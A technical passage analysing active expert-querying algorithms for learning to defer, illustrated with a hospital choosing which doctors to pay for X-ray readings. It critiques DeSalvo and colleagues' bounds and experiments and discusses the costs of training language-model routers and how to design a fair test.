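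where P<sub>j</sub> is the price of one reading and σ<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of the doctor's results. A doctor who is right on a fraction a of the images has σ = √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.36 for the generalist at 85% and 0.22 for the radiologist at 95%. The generalist's results are cheaper and less predictable, so the rule buys more of them. For a budget of €100,000, it gives:

| Rule | Generalist's readings | Radiologist's readings | Standard error of the difference in accuracy |
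|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.94 points |
| Price only | 3,330 | 1,670 | 0.82 points |
| Price and variability | 4,500 | 1,370 | 0.79 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the prices, which the hospital knows in advance. It must guess the standard deviations or estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a bad guess here would do little harm.

For the querying algorithm, the relevant variability is that of the weighted loss. An option's term is zero when its answer is wrong, and otherwise it is proportional to the difference between the routers' losses. Minimising the variance for a given expected cost then leads to

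$$d_k\,\pi_k\;\propto\;(\text{disagreement about option }k)\times\sqrt{\frac{a_k}{P_k}}$$

where a<sub>k</sub> is the option's accuracy on similar images. The query probability π<sub>k</sub> already equals the disagreement, so the prices belong in the draw. Between the two doctors, the hospital should draw the generalist 65% of the time and the radiologist 35%. This is close to the 2:1 ratio from prices alone. The radiologist's higher accuracy now slightly raises the number of readings to buy, because this loss learns only from correct answers.

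Unequal draws make the proven bound worse. When two doctors are drawn at 2:1, 1/d<sub>min</sub> + 1 rises from 3 to 4. The average price falls from €25 to €20, which pays for a quarter more images, but this does not make up for the larger factor. With two experts and equal query probabilities, the first error bound is lowest with equal draws at any prices, even for routers trained for the same money. The bound depends on the largest possible weight, while the survey rule minimises the variance. The bound is so loose at realistic sample sizes that the variance is the better guide, provided the hospital keeps every draw probability well above zero.

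The online deferral method of Montreuil and colleagues first excludes any expert whose fee is at least as large as the greatest squared error that the free prediction could make, because consulting that expert cannot lower the total of error and fee. That rule does not suit a label budget, where an expert's answer is valuable for later decisions.

The predictor's answers cost nothing, so the hospital should never leave them to a random draw. With equal draws among three options, the predictor is drawn in a third of the rounds, and the method ignores its result in the rest. The hospital can instead include the predictor's term on every image with a weight of 1 and draw only between the doctors. In the round described earlier, this would raise the radiologist's draw probability from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the purchased answer's weight from 9.8 to 6.5. The hospital would buy 50% more labels per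 image, but it could reach the same number of purchases with fewer images and less noise in each comparison.

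## Choosing expert queries in single-stage training

DeSalvo and colleagues adapt their querying algorithm to single-stage training in Appendix E. As in the two-stage version, the hospital queries an expert on cases where the remaining models disagree about that expert. But one loss trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, so the choice of queries also affects how well the predictor learns.

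### How the algorithm differs from the two-stage one

The algorithm minimises the additive loss from the family that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023. This loss has one term for the true class and one for each expert who is right. The version space contains whole models, each with K class scores and J expert scores, rather than routers for one fixed predictor as in the two-stage case. Removing a model therefore removes both its predictor and its deferral rule.

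Each round starts by drawing one of J + 1 options. J of them are the experts, and option 0 stands for the true class.

If the hospital draws option 0, it buys nothing and weights the class term in the loss by 1/d<sub>0</sub>, where d<sub>0</sub> is the probability of drawing option 0. If it draws expert j, the round continues as in the two-stage version. The hospital queries the expert with probability π<sub>j</sub> and weights a purchased answer by 1/(d<sub>j</sub>π<sub>j</sub>).

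Write ℓ<sub>i</sub> for −log p<sub>i</sub> divided by the scaling constant S. One image then adds the following to a model's estimated loss:

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{draw}=0]}{d_0}\,\ell_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ bought}]}{d_j\,\pi_j}\,\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\ell_{K+j}$$

Averaged over the random draws, this equals the full additive loss. With equal draw probabilities, the error guarantee is

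$$\text{expected loss}-\text{lowest expected loss}\;\le\;2(J+2)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\,\log\frac{2T(T-1)N^2}{\delta}}$$

where N is the number of models at the start and T the number of images. In the paper's notation, the number of experts plus two replaces the number of experts plus one. The guarantee is no weaker for the same hospital, however, because the two-stage count of experts already includes the predictor. With two doctors the factor is 4 in both designs.

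The guarantee is as loose as before. For 10,000 images, 2,048 models and a failure probability of 5%, it limits the excess loss to 1.38, although the loss never exceeds 1. The proof again has an 8 under the square root where a 2 is enough, and correcting this lowers the bound to 0.69. The hospital would need about 580,000 images to reduce the corrected bound to 0.1.

A single-stage search also needs a larger set of candidates. Combining 2,048 routers with 2,048 predictors would give a hospital 4.2 million models. This only raises the uncorrected bound from 1.38 to 1.64, but measuring the disagreement on each image would take 2,048 times as much work. For continuous families, DeSalvo and colleagues use a finite list that includes a close match for every model in the family. The logarithm of the list's length grows roughly with the number of parameters. With 25 features, 100 classes and two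 doctors, a linear single-stage model has 2,550 weights and a linear router has 75. If that logarithm dominates, the single-stage bound is nearly six times as large as the router's.

The number of classes also affects S, which must be large enough to keep the total loss at or below 1. With two doctors and scores between −1 and 1, a two-stage router needs S to be at least 4.7. A single-stage model needs at least 7.0 for two classes and 19.8 for 100, and the larger S slows the removal of bad models.

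### Known classes that go unused

The hospital knows the true class of every training image, but the algorithm uses the class to train the predictor only when it draws option 0. With 10,000 images, it uses the classes of about 3,333 images if there are two doctors and about 909 if there are ten. With ten doctors, weighting the class term by 11 keeps the loss correct on average but does not recover the information in the unused classes.

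Suppose the archive has 30 similar images, 18 showing pneumonia and 12 healthy. An ordinary classifier would learn that pneumonia is more likely. If each image has a one in three chance of contributing its class, the healthy images in the sample outnumber the pneumonia images about 17% of the time and equal them in number another 12%.

The sampling also distorts the comparison between predicting and deferring. Among 100 similar images, about 33 draws should select option 0, with a standard deviation of nearly 5. After weighting, the class term totals 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so chance alone can make predicting seem 14% better or worse than it is.

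The remedy is to include the class term in every round with a weight of 1 and draw only among the experts, as with the predictor's free answers in two-stage training.

$$\ell_y+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } j \text{ bought}]}{d_j\,\pi_j}\,\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\ell_{K+j}$$

This estimate is still unbiased because the class term no longer depends on the draw, and each expert's weight still cancels the probability of querying that expert.

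The variance falls as well. For two models and one image, let D<sub>0</sub> be the difference between their class terms, and D<sub>j</sub> the difference between their terms for expert j, which is zero if the expert is wrong. With equal draw probabilities in both versions, the variance of the estimated difference in loss falls by

$$J D_0^2-2D_0\sum_{j}D_j+\sum_j\frac{D_j^2}{\pi_j}\;\ge\;\sum_j\,(D_0-D_j)^2$$

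The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the change never increases the variance on any image. Here is an example with two models that differ in only one score, the one for the true class:

| Action | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the true class | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Name the other class | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defer to the generalist | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defer to the radiologist | 0.4 | 0.2 |

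The radiologist is right about this image and the generalist is wrong. With S = 7.0, the variance of the estimated difference falls from 0.37 to 0.19 if no other models remain.

The example also shows that the single-stage algorithm can pay for an expert's answer when free data could answer the same question. All the shares must add up to 1, so a higher score for the true class halves both doctors' shares. The two models then assign the doctors different shares, and the algorithm sometimes buys the doctors' answers. But the true class separates the models more strongly than the radiologist's answer would, because the class terms differ by 1.10 before scaling and the radiologist's terms by 0.69.

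### What this does to the number of queries

As in two-stage training, drawing only among the experts increases the number of queries at first. With J experts and the same query probabilities, the expected number of queries is (J + 1)/J times as large, which is 50% more with two experts but only 10% more with ten.

The hospital can avoid the increase by drawing no expert in one round out of J + 1. It then buys as many answers as under the original algorithm, but still uses every true class. In the example, this lowers the variance from 0.37 to 0.29. This version does not guarantee a lower variance in general, however. If one model has the higher loss for the true class and for every correct expert, the original draw can have the lower variance, because it never counts the class and an expert in the same round.

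Using every class should also reduce later expert queries, since the algorithm can remove models with poor predictors sooner. The reduction depends on how much of the disagreement comes from the class scores. The worst-case error bound would not change. Its factor is still J + 2 because the class terms can differ by up to 1 and the weighted expert terms by up to J.

The hospital could go further and compute each model's class loss on the whole archive before buying anything. After 100 rounds, it would be comparing models on 10,000 true classes and a few purchased answers. The existing proof is for images taken one at a time and would need changes to cover this. In practice, though, the hospital has little reason to hold back classes it has already paid for.

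### A minimum loss that training cannot avoid

DeSalvo and colleagues describe the single-stage query bound as growing like √T, up to logarithms, in the realizable case, just as in two-stage training. The bound is

$$\text{expected queries}\;\le\;4\theta\kappa\Bigl(L^*T+O\Bigl((J+2)\sqrt{T\log(NT/\delta)}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

when all draws have equal probability. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient, κ the slope asymmetry and L* the lowest expected surrogate loss of any model. The number of queries can grow like √T only if L* is zero or close to it. With the logistic loss, that is impossible in single-stage training if the experts are often right. The paper does not mention this limit, but it follows directly from the loss.

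Suppose m experts are right about an image. The additive loss then has m + 1 terms, whose shares can total at most 1. Before scaling, the loss is smallest when each share is 1/(m + 1), so

$$\text{single-stage loss}\;\ge\;(m+1)\log(m+1)$$

The minimum loss is 2 log 2 (about 1.39) when one expert is correct and 3 log 3 (about 3.30) when two are. Even a model that can predict the class and the experts' answers with certainty has this loss, because it must divide probability among several correct actions.

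In two-stage training, the predictor is one of the options and gets a term only if it is right. If m of the options are right, the minimum is m log m, which is zero when m is 1. The two designs therefore compare as follows:

| Who is right about the image | Minimum loss, two-stage | Minimum loss, single-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fixed predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Only one doctor | 0 | 1.39 |
| The fixed predictor and one doctor | 1.39 | 1.39 |
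| Both doctors, but not the predictor | 1.39 | 3.30 |
| All three | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Single-stage training always counts the true class as a correct action, as if the predictor were never wrong. The minimum is therefore zero only on images that every expert gets wrong.

That conflicts with another part of the theory, where DeSalvo and colleagues say that κ is finite if at least one expert is right on every example. Under this condition, the single-stage loss is at least 1.39 on every example, so L* cannot be near zero. The query bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of images under the same condition that should make it useful.

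In two-stage training, the same condition allows a loss near zero only if exactly one option is right on almost every image, which is not the case in most hospitals. Suppose both doctors are right on 85% of images, only the radiologist on 10%, and neither on 5%. The average minimum loss is 2.94 in single-stage training. In two-stage training, it is 2.41 if a fixed predictor is right on 70% of each group. The minimum losses of the two designs differ greatly in the best case, but much less in a hospital where the doctors and the predictor usually agree.

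Scaling the loss does not remove the minimum. The next table uses two classes, two doctors and the smallest S that works for each range of scores. It sets θ and κ to 1 and includes only the L* term of the bound. On each image, exactly one of the three options is right in the two-stage column, and exactly one doctor is right in the single-stage column.

| Range of scores | Share of images queried, two-stage bound | Share of images queried, single-stage bound |
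|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 20% | 93% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.2% | 31% |

In the two-stage case, a wider range of scores lets the loss approach zero, but κ then rises well above 1. In the single-stage case, the unscaled loss stays at or above 1.39 for any range. The bound is uninformative in both rows because, with these values of S, the single-stage algorithm would request expert answers on at most about 27% of images even if it never removed a model.

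None of this weakens the error guarantee, which bounds the difference between the trained model's loss and the best model's loss. The unavoidable loss is part of both, so it cancels.

### A weak bound does not mean many queries

The actual number of queries may still grow slowly. The L* term comes from a proof step that bounds the distance between two models by κ times the sum of their losses. If both models have the minimum loss of 1.39, the bound is 2.77κ, even when they are the same model and the distance is zero.

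The excess loss is more informative. If one doctor is right about an image and a model's loss on that image is 0.01 above the minimum, the model must assign that doctor a share between about 0.45 and 0.55. As the allowed excess loss shrinks, the remaining models must differ less in the shares they assign to correct experts, and the query probabilities fall.

That suggests a different growth rate. The permitted disagreement shrinks like the square root of the excess loss, and the slack shrinks like 1/√t. Leaving out constants, the query probabilities then add up to roughly T<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1,000 queries for 10,000 images and 32,000 for a million. This calculation is rough and covers only problems where the image determines both the class and who is right, but it shows that a sharper proof might recover part of the promised saving.

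Such a proof would also have to avoid using κ, which can be infinite even when one expert is always right. Suppose the generalist is right about an image and the radiologist is wrong. Two models both assign 0.40 to the true class and 0.40 to the generalist. The first assigns 0.15 to the radiologist and 0.05 to the wrong class, and the second swaps these two values. Both models have the same training loss, but their log-probabilities for the radiologist differ by log 3. κ divides the total difference between the models by the part that affects training, which is zero here, so κ is infinite.

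The paper's claim that one correct expert keeps κ finite is therefore wrong for single-stage training with several experts. It is also wrong for two-stage training with three or more options, because share can still move between two wrong options. The finite limit calculated earlier for the logistic loss applies only to two options. A short list of models may contain no pair that makes κ infinite, but κ can still be very large.

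The sharper, variance-based bounds have a smaller gap. DeSalvo and colleagues prove them for two-stage training and call the single-stage proofs essentially analogous. But the variance of the single-stage estimate also depends on how much the models disagree about the true class. The single-stage definition of θ covers only disagreement about experts, so the proof would need to include the classes too. Even then, the query bound would contain L*T.

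### Losses without the minimum

The realizable-consistent loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) that sums the shares of wrong actions has no such minimum. Without fees, the loss is zero when the model puts its whole share on correct actions, however many experts are right. The loss also never exceeds 1, so it needs no scaling constant.

However, this loss could make the querying algorithm buy labels forever. Suppose one model always gives the whole share to the true class, and another always gives it to a radiologist who is never wrong. Both have zero loss, so the algorithm never removes either. They disagree completely about the radiologist, so the query probability stays at 1 whenever the draw selects that doctor, and the hospital would keep paying for labels to choose between two equally good models.

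A stopping rule would solve this. Every remaining model satisfies the error guarantee, so the hospital can stop buying labels and use any of them once the guarantee is good enough. With the present bounds, that could take a very long time, so an error estimate on held-out images would probably be more useful.

The separate expert heads that Montreuil and colleagues proposed look like a better basis for a querying algorithm. If the image determines both the class and which experts are right, every term can approach zero, even when all the experts are right. Disagreement about the class scores also does not change the experts' estimated accuracies.

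L* would still be above zero for experts whose mistakes follow no pattern. A radiologist who is wrong on a random 5% of images contributes at least 0.20 before weighting, and a generalist who is wrong on a random 15% contributes 0.42. This loss comes from uncertainty about the experts, whereas the additive loss has a positive minimum even without any uncertainty. Changing the loss is therefore worthwhile, but the change cannot guarantee slow growth in every hospital. DeSalvo and colleagues do not analyse separate heads, and their theorems do not cover them.

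### Expert noise reaches the predictor

In Mao and colleagues' two-stage design, an unrepresentative set of purchased answers may make the router send cases to the wrong doctor, but it does not change the predictor's diagnoses. In a single-stage system, it can change those diagnoses too.

Suppose a model gives the true class a share of 0.6, the radiologist is right, and the generalist is wrong. The draw selects each option with probability 1/3, and the query probability is 0.1, so the hospital has a 1 in 30 chance of buying the radiologist's answer. The next table shows the gradient for the true class's score before scaling. A positive gradient means training lowers the score.

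| What happens in the round | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The draw gives the class | 10/30 | −1.2 |
| The hospital buys the radiologist's answer | 1/30 | +18 |
| Anything else | 19/30 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.2 |

The average change in the class score is the same as with every expert label, since the loss is lowest when the true class and the radiologist each have half the share. But this small average combines many rounds with no change, some that raise the class score, and a rare one that lowers it sharply. In that rare round, the model becomes much less confident in a correct diagnosis because the hospital happened to buy a correct answer from a doctor.

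If every round includes the class term and the draw is only between the doctors, the largest gradient falls to 11.6, which is still large. Raising the minimum query probability would reduce it further but require more expert queries.

The same noise appears in the class targets, since their denominator is one plus the sum of accuracies that Liu and colleagues blame for underfitting. With few purchased answers, that sum is very uncertain. For example, a hospital might have 30 similar images whose class is certain, a radiologist who is always right and a generalist who is always wrong. If the hospital buys the radiologist's answer for each image with probability 1/30, it expects to buy one answer from the radiologist. It buys none 36% of the time, one 37% and more than one 26%. The target for the class is then 1, 1/2, or 1/3 or less, respectively, even if the class term counts on every image.

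A flexible enough model would still rank the classes correctly and make mistakes only about when to defer. But real networks share layers across many kinds of image, so a large gradient from one purchased answer can also change the diagnosis on images that no doctor has read. Separate heads remove the direct effect on the class scores, but not the effect through shared layers.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* tests how noisy expert costs affect a two-stage router that sends each exam question to one of three fixed language models, with fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. When the researchers added 20% random variation to the estimated costs, the deferral loss of the standard two-stage method rose from 0.928 to 1.054. Without the noise, that router had sent every question to the smallest model, so the noise made it worse than always choosing that model. The loss of the researchers' margin-based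 method rose only from 0.813 to 0.826.

The language models in that test were fixed, so they could not get worse. Importance weights also add far more noise to each entry than the test did. If the hospital buys a correct answer with probability 1/30, that answer enters the loss as 30 when it is bought and 0 when it is not, a standard deviation of 540% around its true value of 1. Averaging over many images reduces this noise, but the label budget limits how many answers there are to average.

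Whether this makes the predictor much worse in practice is an open question. DeSalvo and colleagues report no single-stage experiment in a revised version of their paper. They claim large savings in training cost for both algorithms in the abstract, but test only the two-stage algorithm, on ten datasets.

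## Testing whether selective querying saves labels

DeSalvo and colleagues report that their two-stage algorithm matched the accuracy of full querying with less than 40% of the expert labels. Most of that saving comes from limiting queries to one per example. Their experiments don't separately measure how much choosing queries by disagreement adds.

### Ten datasets with one expert per class

Six of the ten public datasets have two classes (Cod-rna, Covtype, Shuttle, Skin, Phishing and HIGGS). DNA and Connect-4 have three, Pendigits has ten and Letter has 26. The researchers simulated one expert for each class. Each expert is always right on examples from that class and guesses uniformly among all the classes on other examples. There is no added penalty for consulting an expert.

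The algorithm chose from a fixed list of 2,048 logistic-regression routers, or 4,096 on Cod-rna, Covtype and Shuttle. Each router came from a random sample of 30 to 500 examples. The baseline was the 2023 two-stage method of Mao and colleagues, which used every expert's answer to every example. Both methods used the logistic loss and ran five trials per dataset with different random splits.

Accuracy was about the same for both methods. It hardly varied between trials on the two-class datasets and varied most on Letter. The researchers report query figures of 35–40% on two-class datasets and below 30% on datasets with more classes. These must be the shares of labels queried, although the researchers call them reductions in places. A 35% reduction would mean querying 65% of the labels, but a method that makes at most one query per example can't query more than 50% of the labels from two experts.

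### How much the limit saves by itself

| Experts | Datasets | Most that one query per example can buy | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Six two-class datasets | 50% | about 35–40% |
| 3 | DNA, Connect-4 | 33% | below 30% |
| 10 | Pendigits | 10% | below 30% |
| 26 | Letter | 3.8% | below 30% |

With two experts, the limit alone removes half of the labels. The disagreement rule removes another 10 to 15 percentage points, so the algorithm queried an expert on 70–80% of the examples. On Pendigits and Letter, any method with the same limit would use far less than 30% of the labels, regardless of how it chose its queries.

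The label saving grows with the number of experts mainly because full querying needs more labels with each added expert, though DeSalvo and colleagues present the larger saving as a sign that the method scales well. An earlier version of their paper described the multi-class results as less favourable than the two-class ones. They reversed that judgement after counting all the labels the comparison method uses.

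The experiments lack a simple baseline that picks one expert uniformly at random for each example and always queries that expert. Because every expert is equally likely to be chosen, two-stage training would need neither importance weights nor a version space, and it could use any router that gradient descent can train. With two experts, this baseline would query 50% of the labels. If it were as accurate as the selective method, the disagreement rule would reduce label queries by a further 20–30%, not the 60–65% that a comparison with full querying suggests.

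Even that smaller saving might not come from choosing queries well. A larger scaling constant for the loss also lowers the number of queries, and the researchers do not give the value they used. A second baseline should therefore query one random expert on a random 75% of the examples, to match the method's number of queries.

### Whether the algorithm ruled out any routers

The theoretical threshold for removing a router from the version space is very high when there are many experts. Letter leaves 15,000 examples for training. With 26 experts, 2,048 routers and a 5% chance of failure, the threshold after the last example is

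$$27\times\sqrt{\frac{8\times 38.2}{15{,}000}}\approx 3.9$$

The loss ranges from 0 to 1, but the algorithm would remove a router only if its loss appeared to exceed the best router's by almost 4. Correcting the unnecessarily large constant in the proof halves this threshold to 1.9, which is still too high, so the algorithm would remove almost no routers with either value. With two experts, 4,096 routers and 100,000 examples, the threshold is 0.18, and the algorithm could remove some routers.

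DeSalvo and colleagues don't report the threshold or the failure probability they used. If they set the threshold by the formula, the queries on Letter depended almost entirely on how much the initial routers disagreed. If they used a lower threshold, which the error guarantee doesn't cover, the algorithm may well have adapted to the answers it received. Reporting how many routers remained would show which happened.

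### An unusually easy routing problem

The simulated experts make routing almost the same task as classification. If an example belongs to class k with probability η<sub>k</sub>, the expert for that class is right with probability η<sub>k</sub> + (1 − η<sub>k</sub>)/K. The best expert is therefore always the one for the most probable class. A router that identifies the class with probability q gives the system an accuracy of

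$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}$$

If q is 70% on Letter, the system is right on 71.2% of cases, while an ordinary classifier of the same skill would be right on 70% without consulting anyone. The experts add only the 1.2 points they get by guessing correctly. With two classes, guesses are right more often, so a q of 90% gives 95% accuracy, but any difference in skill between two routers also produces only half as large a difference in accuracy. The experiments include no trained predictor among the options, so they do not test the decision between predicting and deferring.

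Since the true classes are known, a method that needs far fewer expert labels should work on these data. One could train a classifier on the classes, which takes no expert labels, and then query the experts to find out which expert belongs to which class. Five answers from each expert on each class would be plenty, because an expert who guesses among 26 classes is right five times in a row only about once in 12 million attempts. On Letter, this takes 3,380 queries, compared with 390,000 for full querying and 15,000 for one query per example.

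The list of routers may also account for much of the result. The researchers do not state whether they fitted the routers to true classes or to expert answers. If they used true classes, the list already contained reasonable solutions. If they used expert answers, fitting the routers used nearly all the labels before the algorithm made its first query, because 2,048 samples of about 265 examples would draw each of the 15,000 examples about 36 times on average.

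The list of candidate routers seems to have mattered on Letter. Each expert is right on only 7.5% of examples and the loss ignores wrong answers, so even 15,000 queries would yield only about 1,100 correct answers, or 43 per expert. That may be enough to pick a good router from a list, but it is very little for training one from scratch. A simple check is to measure the accuracy of a router drawn at random from the list. If it is close to the accuracy of the best router, matching full querying is no great achievement.

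### One random answer per prompt

Routing between language models closely resembles two-stage deferral, with the models as experts, and researchers have tried the random baseline in this setting. In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) trained routers for seven models on about 40,000 prompts. They compared training on every model's result for each prompt with training on one randomly chosen model's result, which uses a seventh of the labels.

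| Router | Correct answers: all labels, one random label | Chose the fastest correct model: all labels, one random label |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 52.3%, 71.8% | 34.4%, 14.9% |
| Small neural network | 52.0%, 83.6% | 38.2%, 14.6% |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 9.1% |

With sparse labels, the routers shifted towards accurate but slow models. Li, Emelin and colleagues explain that one result per prompt does not show whether a faster model would also have been correct. That is true, but the deferral rule needs only a known penalty for slowness and each model's accuracy on similar prompts, which can be estimated from different prompts for each model. The shift is therefore weak evidence against random labels. It does show that a router trained only on whether answers were correct will not account for speed, and that a test reporting only accuracy would count the shift as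 an improvement.

Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, provide better evidence on how well a router can learn from one label per prompt, though their method chooses which model to query instead of drawing it at random. It favours models that look accurate on a group of related prompts or that it has rarely tried on that group. On a benchmark with 12 models, one label per prompt gave a peak accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 63.1% with all 12 labels. On another benchmark, with 11 models, the router needed two labels per prompt to match the best single model.

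They also compared their selection rule with random choice at four labels per prompt. With the same estimator trained on each set of labels, the rule reached 63.4% and random choice 61.8%. But the rule favours strong models, which tend to cost more, so the selected third of the labels cost 54% as much as the full table.

Lai and colleagues therefore count how many prompts a router must serve before its savings over the best single model repay the cost of its labels. The router trained on randomly chosen labels broke even after about 3,800 prompts, and the one trained on labels chosen by the selection rule after 5,300. The second router is cheaper to run, so its total cost should fall below that of the first after roughly 20,000 to 25,000 prompts. The better method depends on how long the system will be in use, which a count of queries would not show. These figures come from one split of the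 data, and the researchers picked each router's best operating point on the test set, so the real savings are probably smaller.

### The bill for a table of model outputs

Researchers still usually train these routers on full tables. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building them, sends every training query to every candidate model. *IRT-Router* (2025) used 24,430 training queries and 20 models, for a total of 488,600 outputs.

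In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report paying $2,771.84 to run 12,446 prompts through 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and score the answers. About $500 of that paid for language models to judge answers. The next table compares the total with the costs of two cheaper plans, assuming that judging costs the same per answer on average. The last plan applies the square-root rule from survey sampling to the models' average prices.

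| Plan | Answers | Model charges | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model on every prompt | 161,520 | $2,272 | $500 | $2,772 |
| One random model per prompt | 12,446 | $175 | $38 | $213 |
| One model per prompt, cheap models more often | 12,446 | $96 | $38 | $135 |

The last plan buys about 2,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3 but only 290 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas equal draws would buy about 960 from each. The 290 answers could be too few to learn which questions justify Gemini's higher price.

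Model prices differ so much that the percentage of labels saved is a poor guide to the percentage of money saved. Running the whole set of prompts cost $768.53 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $16.22 with DeepSeek-V3. Leaving out the six cheapest models would save 46% of the labels but only 10% of the model charges, while leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would save 15% of the labels and 52% of the charges. The price also depends on the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4, 45% of the total charge came from 278 tasks that required several steps and tool use, about 2% of the prompts.

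Whether the labeling cost is worth reducing depends on how many prompts the router will handle. GPT-5, the most accurate single model, cost 3.3 cents per prompt, and the best router in the benchmark matched its accuracy for 31.7% less. At a saving of 1.1 cents per prompt, the full table pays for itself after about 261,000 prompts. A table with one random answer per prompt would pay for itself after about 20,000 if the router trained on it were equally good, but nobody has shown that for these data.

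For a busy service, $2,772 is a small sum. Adding a model to an existing pool can cost even less. *R2-Router* (2026) puts the cost of adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview at under $50 in model charges, plus half an hour of training on one graphics card. DeSalvo and colleagues cite expensive language models as a main reason to limit queries, but the case for limiting them is much stronger when the experts are people. Two doctors charging €10 and €40 per reading would cost €500,000 in total if each read 10,000 X-rays. Long tasks and very large pools could make cost a serious problem for language models too.

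### Designing a fair test

A fair test would give every method the same budget and plot the finished system's performance against the amount spent. For example, with 10,000 examples and two experts whose labels cost the same, the budget could be 7,500 queries, about what the selective algorithm used on the two-class datasets.

| How to spend 7,500 queries | What a comparison with selective querying would reveal |
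|---|---|
| One random expert on each of 7,500 random examples | Whether disagreement is a good guide to what to buy |
| Both experts on 3,750 random examples | Whether it helps to spread the queries over more examples |
| One random expert on each of 7,500 examples, with the missing answers filled in by estimates | Whether statistical estimates can replace informative queries |

Querying every expert on fewer examples is a serious alternative to selective querying. *FlexRouter* (2026), which selects sets of language models, kept every model's label on a random quarter of its training queries and came within 2.4 percentage points of its score with all the queries. It did not test using labels from only some of the models on each query.

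The simplest way to fill in missing results is with each expert's average, as *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) does for gaps in one benchmark. This treats an expert as equally good at everything, which obscures the differences a router has to learn. For deferral, a better baseline would use each expert's average on each true class. This would have worked very well on the simulated experts above.

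The experts in the test should be real, because real experts tend to find the same cases hard. Researchers can use an existing table of every expert's answer to every case and hide each answer until a method requests it, so the test needs no new labels. Li, Emelin and colleagues do this to simulate a router that learns from its own choices. For human experts, researchers could use existing collections of answers, such as the mouse-bone images with eight annotators.

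Prompts that few models answer correctly deserve a separate score. In a test by Li, Zhang and colleagues with 20 small models, at most three models were right on each of 12% of the prompts. Two of the leading routers answered only 23–25% of those prompts correctly, even though they had trained on full labels. If just one of 20 models is right about a prompt, a single random query has a 5% chance of finding it. Selective querying might do better, or it might stop querying a specialist too early. Either outcome would barely change overall accuracy.

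Experts should also differ in the price they charge per label and the fee they charge per consultation on a new case. The horizontal axis should show the money spent on labels, and the score should be the average error plus fee on new cases. If the score leaves out the fee, a method that always consults the best expert can look excellent. The plot should also include the best single expert as a reference, because several routers that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested, including a commercial one, were less accurate than GPT-5 alone.

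The test needs to include the predictor as one of the options. It should report the predictor's accuracy on all cases and on the cases it does not defer, because sparse labels can make the predictor less accurate in single-stage training.

Methods should be compared at several label budgets, since one may beat another with 5% of the labels and lose to it with 30%. Lai and colleagues tested between seven and nine budgets on each of their main benchmarks, and their results did not improve steadily with more labels. Some of that variation is probably noise. Five trials are also few for showing that two methods are equally accurate. If the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across trials, five trials give a 95% interval of about 1.2 points either side of the average. That margin is larger than many of the accuracy differences between competing deferral losses,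 so researchers should decide beforehand how much accuracy a method can lose and still count as a match, and run enough trials to detect a loss of that size.

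## Training from an incomplete table of expert labels

A hospital that trains on archived X-rays can't choose its expert labels, because each X-ray has a true class and answers only from the doctors who happened to read it. Alves and colleagues designed their fraud detection system for similar records, with one expert's answer per case. Research datasets have gaps too. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H for human expert labels on CIFAR-10, but it covers only 10,000 of the 60,000 images.

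The simplest approach is to train on the answers that exist. If an expert has answered too few examples for that, the hospital can try to estimate the missing answers from similar images or from other experts' answers.

### Training each head on the available answers

The separate expert heads that Montreuil and colleagues proposed need no correction when answers are missing at random, because training can leave out the terms for the missing answers. The following deduction extends this to archives in which doctors read some kinds of image more often than others.

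Let ρ<sub>j</sub>(x) be the probability that the archive contains expert j's answer for an image like x. If this probability depends only on the image, the answers in the archive are right as often as the missing ones would have been. Averaged over similar images, the head's loss is

$$\rho_j(x)\,\bigl[-a_j\log u_j-(1-a_j)\log(1-u_j)\bigr]$$

where a<sub>j</sub> is the expert's accuracy on such images and u<sub>j</sub> the head's estimate. The factor ρ<sub>j</sub>(x) changes how much these images count, but the loss is still lowest when u<sub>j</sub> equals a<sub>j</sub>. No importance weights are necessary, provided that ρ<sub>j</sub>(x) is above zero and the head is flexible enough to fit each kind of image separately.

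Suppose hard and easy images are equally common, and the radiologist is right on 70% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones. The archive has the radiologist's answers for 80% of the hard images and 20% of the easy ones. A flexible head learns 0.70 for hard images and 0.95 for easy ones. A head that outputs the same value for every image learns 0.75, although the radiologist's average accuracy is 0.825. Weighting the labeled images would correct that average, but routing depends on the two separate values, so a more flexible head is the better remedy.

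The argument fails if the choice of images also depends on the true class. Suppose that 30% of images of some kind show pneumonia, and that the generalist is right on 60% of those and 95% of the healthy ones. Its overall accuracy is then 84.5%. If the hospital asks the generalist about every pneumonia image but only a fifth of the healthy ones, 68% of the answers concern pneumonia, and the head learns an accuracy of 71%. Collecting more data in the same way would not help. Weighting each answer on a healthy image by 5 restores the 84.5%.

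The hospital could also avoid weights here by giving the head the true class as an extra input during training. The head would then learn 0.60 and 0.95 separately. For a new image, the system would average the two values using the predictor's class probabilities, so errors in those probabilities would carry over into the average.

Montreuil and colleagues have not tested separate heads in this way. On CIFAR-10H, they filled in the missing answers instead of leaving out the terms for those answers. The clearest limitation is having too few answers from each expert. Twenty answers from a doctor who is right 85% of the time give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the head needs such estimates for many kinds of image.

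### Predicting the missing answers

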